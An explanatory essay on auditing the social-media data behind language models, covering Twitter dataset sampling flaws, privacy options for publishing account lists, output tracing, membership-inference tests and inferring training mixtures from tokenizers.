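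Anyone who downloads the file can check its dates. Each row includes a date and the tweet's ID, and Twitter's IDs have contained the time of posting since November 2010, so a script could compare the two across the whole dataset.

The mistake would have mattered to anyone trying to predict a skew, because tweets from 2010 would have come from a smaller platform with shorter posts. The experiment would then have had little relevance to the viral posts in a modern training set.

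Xing and colleagues describe a million tweets, but the dataset has 88,084,332. Their figures fit a sample of about a million, since 1.3% of a million is 13,000 long tweets and they had at most about 12,000 in the control group. The paper doesn't explain how they drew the sample. Choosing rows at random would be fine, but the accounts in the dataset average about 600 tweets each. If the file groups tweets by author and they took the first million rows, the sample would come from only about 1,700 accounts.

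The list of accounts may also be unusual. A companion table, enryu43's *twitter100m_users*, gives the follower count and verification status of 145,842 accounts. About 3% of tweets in the experiment's sample drew more than 500 reactions, which seems high for Twitter as a whole and suggests that the list favours prominent people. If so, the "random tweets" in the brain-rot comparison were random only within that list. The blog post may explain how the accounts were chosen, but a model developer who read only the card would have no warning that the sample might be skewed.

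The card for the companion table doesn't give the date when enryu43 read the verified badges. That date matters because Twitter began selling badges in late 2022 and started removing the old ones in April 2023, the same month as the first upload of the tweets. The accounts marked "verified" in this table could therefore be notable, paying or a mixture of both, depending on that date.

Despite these gaps, the data is unusually easy to examine. It includes the username and full text of each tweet, so anyone can count the posts per account, which is impossible with the much better documented CommunityLM. The drawback of this openness is that people's tweets stay in the file even if they delete them from X.

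### Publishing names and protecting people

Only the first field might need names, and the harm from publishing them depends heavily on whose they are. CommunityLM began with 930 politicians, who are public figures, and publishing their accounts would harm nobody. The 254,974 people whom the researchers sorted by party are mostly private individuals. A published list would attach a political label to each of them that they never gave the researchers. If one label in twenty were wrong, the list would misdescribe almost 13,000 people. A correct label could be worse for someone with a hostile employer, and EU data-protection law gives political opinions special protection.

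Aggregate tables avoid naming anyone. *THIS Was Twitter* releases statistics such as the number of tweets and users per country, and a blog post about the data, *THIS Was Twitter, and Now You Can Study it Too* (2025), describes the approach as "No usernames. Just aggregate behavior". Tables like these could fill in nearly every field in the proposed record, including posts per account. A developer would have to merge very small groups, because a group like "accounts in this town with over 10,000 posts" might contain only one person. The main weakness is that readers have to trust the totals.

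Another option is to publish a hash of each username, a string that can't easily be turned back into the name. But anyone who already has a name can hash it and look for a match. This would let people find out whether they are on a list, but it would also let an employer check a whole office against the "Republican" file. Adding a secret key prevents that, but then outsiders can't check anything without the key owner's help.

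Hiding names also achieves little if the tweet IDs are public. GESIS's *TweetsKB*, a collection of data on nearly 3.1 billion tweets, has encrypted usernames and no text. GESIS points out that people can use the IDs to retrieve the original tweets, which normally show who wrote them. Sharing IDs instead of text does protect authors who delete their tweets, since a deleted tweet can no longer be retrieved that way.

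A single hash of the entire account list would be more useful for a record. It reveals no names, and an auditor who later receives the list can confirm that it hasn't changed since the developer published the hash. A company therefore couldn't alter the list without being detected after someone complains about its model.

Auditors could then examine the accounts in private. Universities already limit access to some collections. Wharton's *Dataset of Historical Tweets*, for example, lets approved researchers search by username and date. An auditor with similar access could draw a random sample of accounts, test whether they meet the selection rule and publish the error rate. Outsiders would have to rely on the auditor's honesty and skill, as they already do with the developer.

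For a list that implies political views, it seems best to publish the politicians, the selection rule, the aggregate tables and a hash of the full list, and to show the names only to auditors. The public would lose little, because people can usually predict a skew without knowing whether a particular person is on the list. The case for publishing names is stronger when the accounts belong to institutions or politicians, or when a bot imitates one celebrity. A developer could also let people log in to check whether their own account is on the list, which is what most individuals want to know, without revealing this to anyone else.

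### Tracing output back to posts

A record can be detailed and still be false. Without special access, people can check whether tweet lengths fit the stated year and whether a sample matches known totals. Pfeffer and colleagues intended their complete day of tweets as a reference for this kind of work. Retweets made up about half of that day's tweets, so if a developer claims to have a random sample from that day but only a tenth of it is retweets, something has removed most of the retweets.

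Tracing tools go further by searching the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. The tool uses a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts entries. To find the longest match for part of an answer, it looks up where those words would go in the list and compares them with the entries on either side. It then keeps the longest and most distinctive matches and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

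For social-media text, such a tool could show that a distinctive sentence came from a forum missing from the record. It would be especially useful for a model like CommunityLM, which often repeated its training tweets. But short, common phrases would match posts by thousands of people, so they wouldn't help identify which accounts were selected.

Exact matching is also easy to disrupt. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports tests in which researchers renamed variables in code. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of 7 tokens but much worse on passages longer than 15, because each new name broke up a match. A similar problem would arise with tweets if the tool searched the originals but the model was trained on copies with placeholders in place of usernames, as CommunityLM was.

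Liu and colleagues warn that a match between an output and a training document doesn't show that the document caused the output. They also note that tracing could expose personal information in the training data, so a public tracing tool for social-media posts might undo the protection of keeping the list private.

The tool's most important limit is that it needs all the training data, which the developer supplies. If the developer left a subreddit out of both the record and the searchable index, the tool would find no trace of it. An auditor would have to confirm separately that the index matches what the model trained on.

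### Testing whether a model saw a post

Membership tests usually examine whether particular texts or authors contributed to a model (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, *Data Mixture Inference*, 2024). They don't need the training data. A simple version compares the model's next-token loss on a post with the loss of another model that never saw the post. An unusually low loss suggests that the post was in the tested model's training data.

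A positive result only suggests that a model trained on a post, because a post can also be easy to predict if it quotes a song or repeats a popular joke. False alarms add up when few of the tested posts were in the training data. Suppose a test correctly flags 20% of the posts a model trained on and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 1,000 of a million tested posts were in the training data, the test will flag 200 of those and 9,990 others, so only about 2% of its positive results will be right.

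Testing many posts from the same person would help, since a consistent pattern is harder to explain by chance. The difference between suspected and comparison posts might be clear if the model trained on a small collection for ten epochs, but it may almost disappear if the model saw each post once among trillions of tokens. Also, if the suspected posts are from 2022 and the comparison posts are from 2026, a model may find the older ones easier to predict because it learned about 2022 from other text. Many chatbots don't reveal their token probabilities, so this version of the test can't be run on them.

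### Clues in the tokenizer

Developers often publish the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, even when they keep the training data secret. Most use *byte-pair encoding*, which starts with single bytes (roughly, single characters) and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The merge order therefore contains information about the text the developer used to build the tokenizer.

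Hayase and colleagues turn each merge into an inequality. If α_i is the share of source i in the text, and c_i(p) is how often pair p appears in a sample of that source at that step, the pair m that the tokenizer merged next must satisfy:

Σ_i α_i c_i(m) ≥ Σ_i α_i c_i(p), for every other pair p

Suppose that pair m appears 30 times in a sample of Reddit posts and twice in an equal amount of news, while a rival pair appears 10 times and 12 times. If the tokenizer merged m first, then 30α + 2(1 − α) must be at least 10α + 12(1 − α), where α is Reddit's share of the text, so Reddit must have supplied at least a third of it. Thousands of merges narrow the range, and a program finds the shares that best fit all of them.

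The researchers tested the method on known mixtures of five kinds of English text, including web pages, books and code. Its typical error was a little over 1 percentage point, compared with about 20 for random guessing. They didn't include social media as a category. The method could perhaps estimate how much of the text came from a platform if someone had good samples of all the other sources, but distinguishing verified users from everyone else on X would be much harder.

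In rare cases, a tokenizer identifies individual accounts. GPT-2's tokenizer includes " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traces this and several other tokens to r/counting, a subreddit where people take turns posting the next whole number. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, links another token to a user with 163,477 posts there.

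It isn't certain how the names got in. WebText was supposed to contain pages linked from Reddit, not Reddit comments. The archaeology post suggests that someone scraped a chart of the subreddit's most prolific counters, while a commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* blames a dataset of Reddit comments. The comments seem more likely, because a name has to appear very often to get its own token, and a single chart is unlikely to repeat it often enough. If so, OpenAI built the tokenizer partly from text that its description of WebText didn't include.

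That doesn't prove that GPT-2 trained on those comments. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that some tokens rarely or never appear in the model's own training text, which can make the model behave strangely when it encounters them. GPT-4, for instance, read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "jspb", which suggests that the name was rare in its training text. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Hayase and colleagues found that Llama 3's tokenizer copies its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, so a username among them would be a clue to OpenAI's data rather than Meta's. And because only extraordinarily prolific people have their usernames made into tokens, a missing name doesn't show whether a developer used that person's posts.
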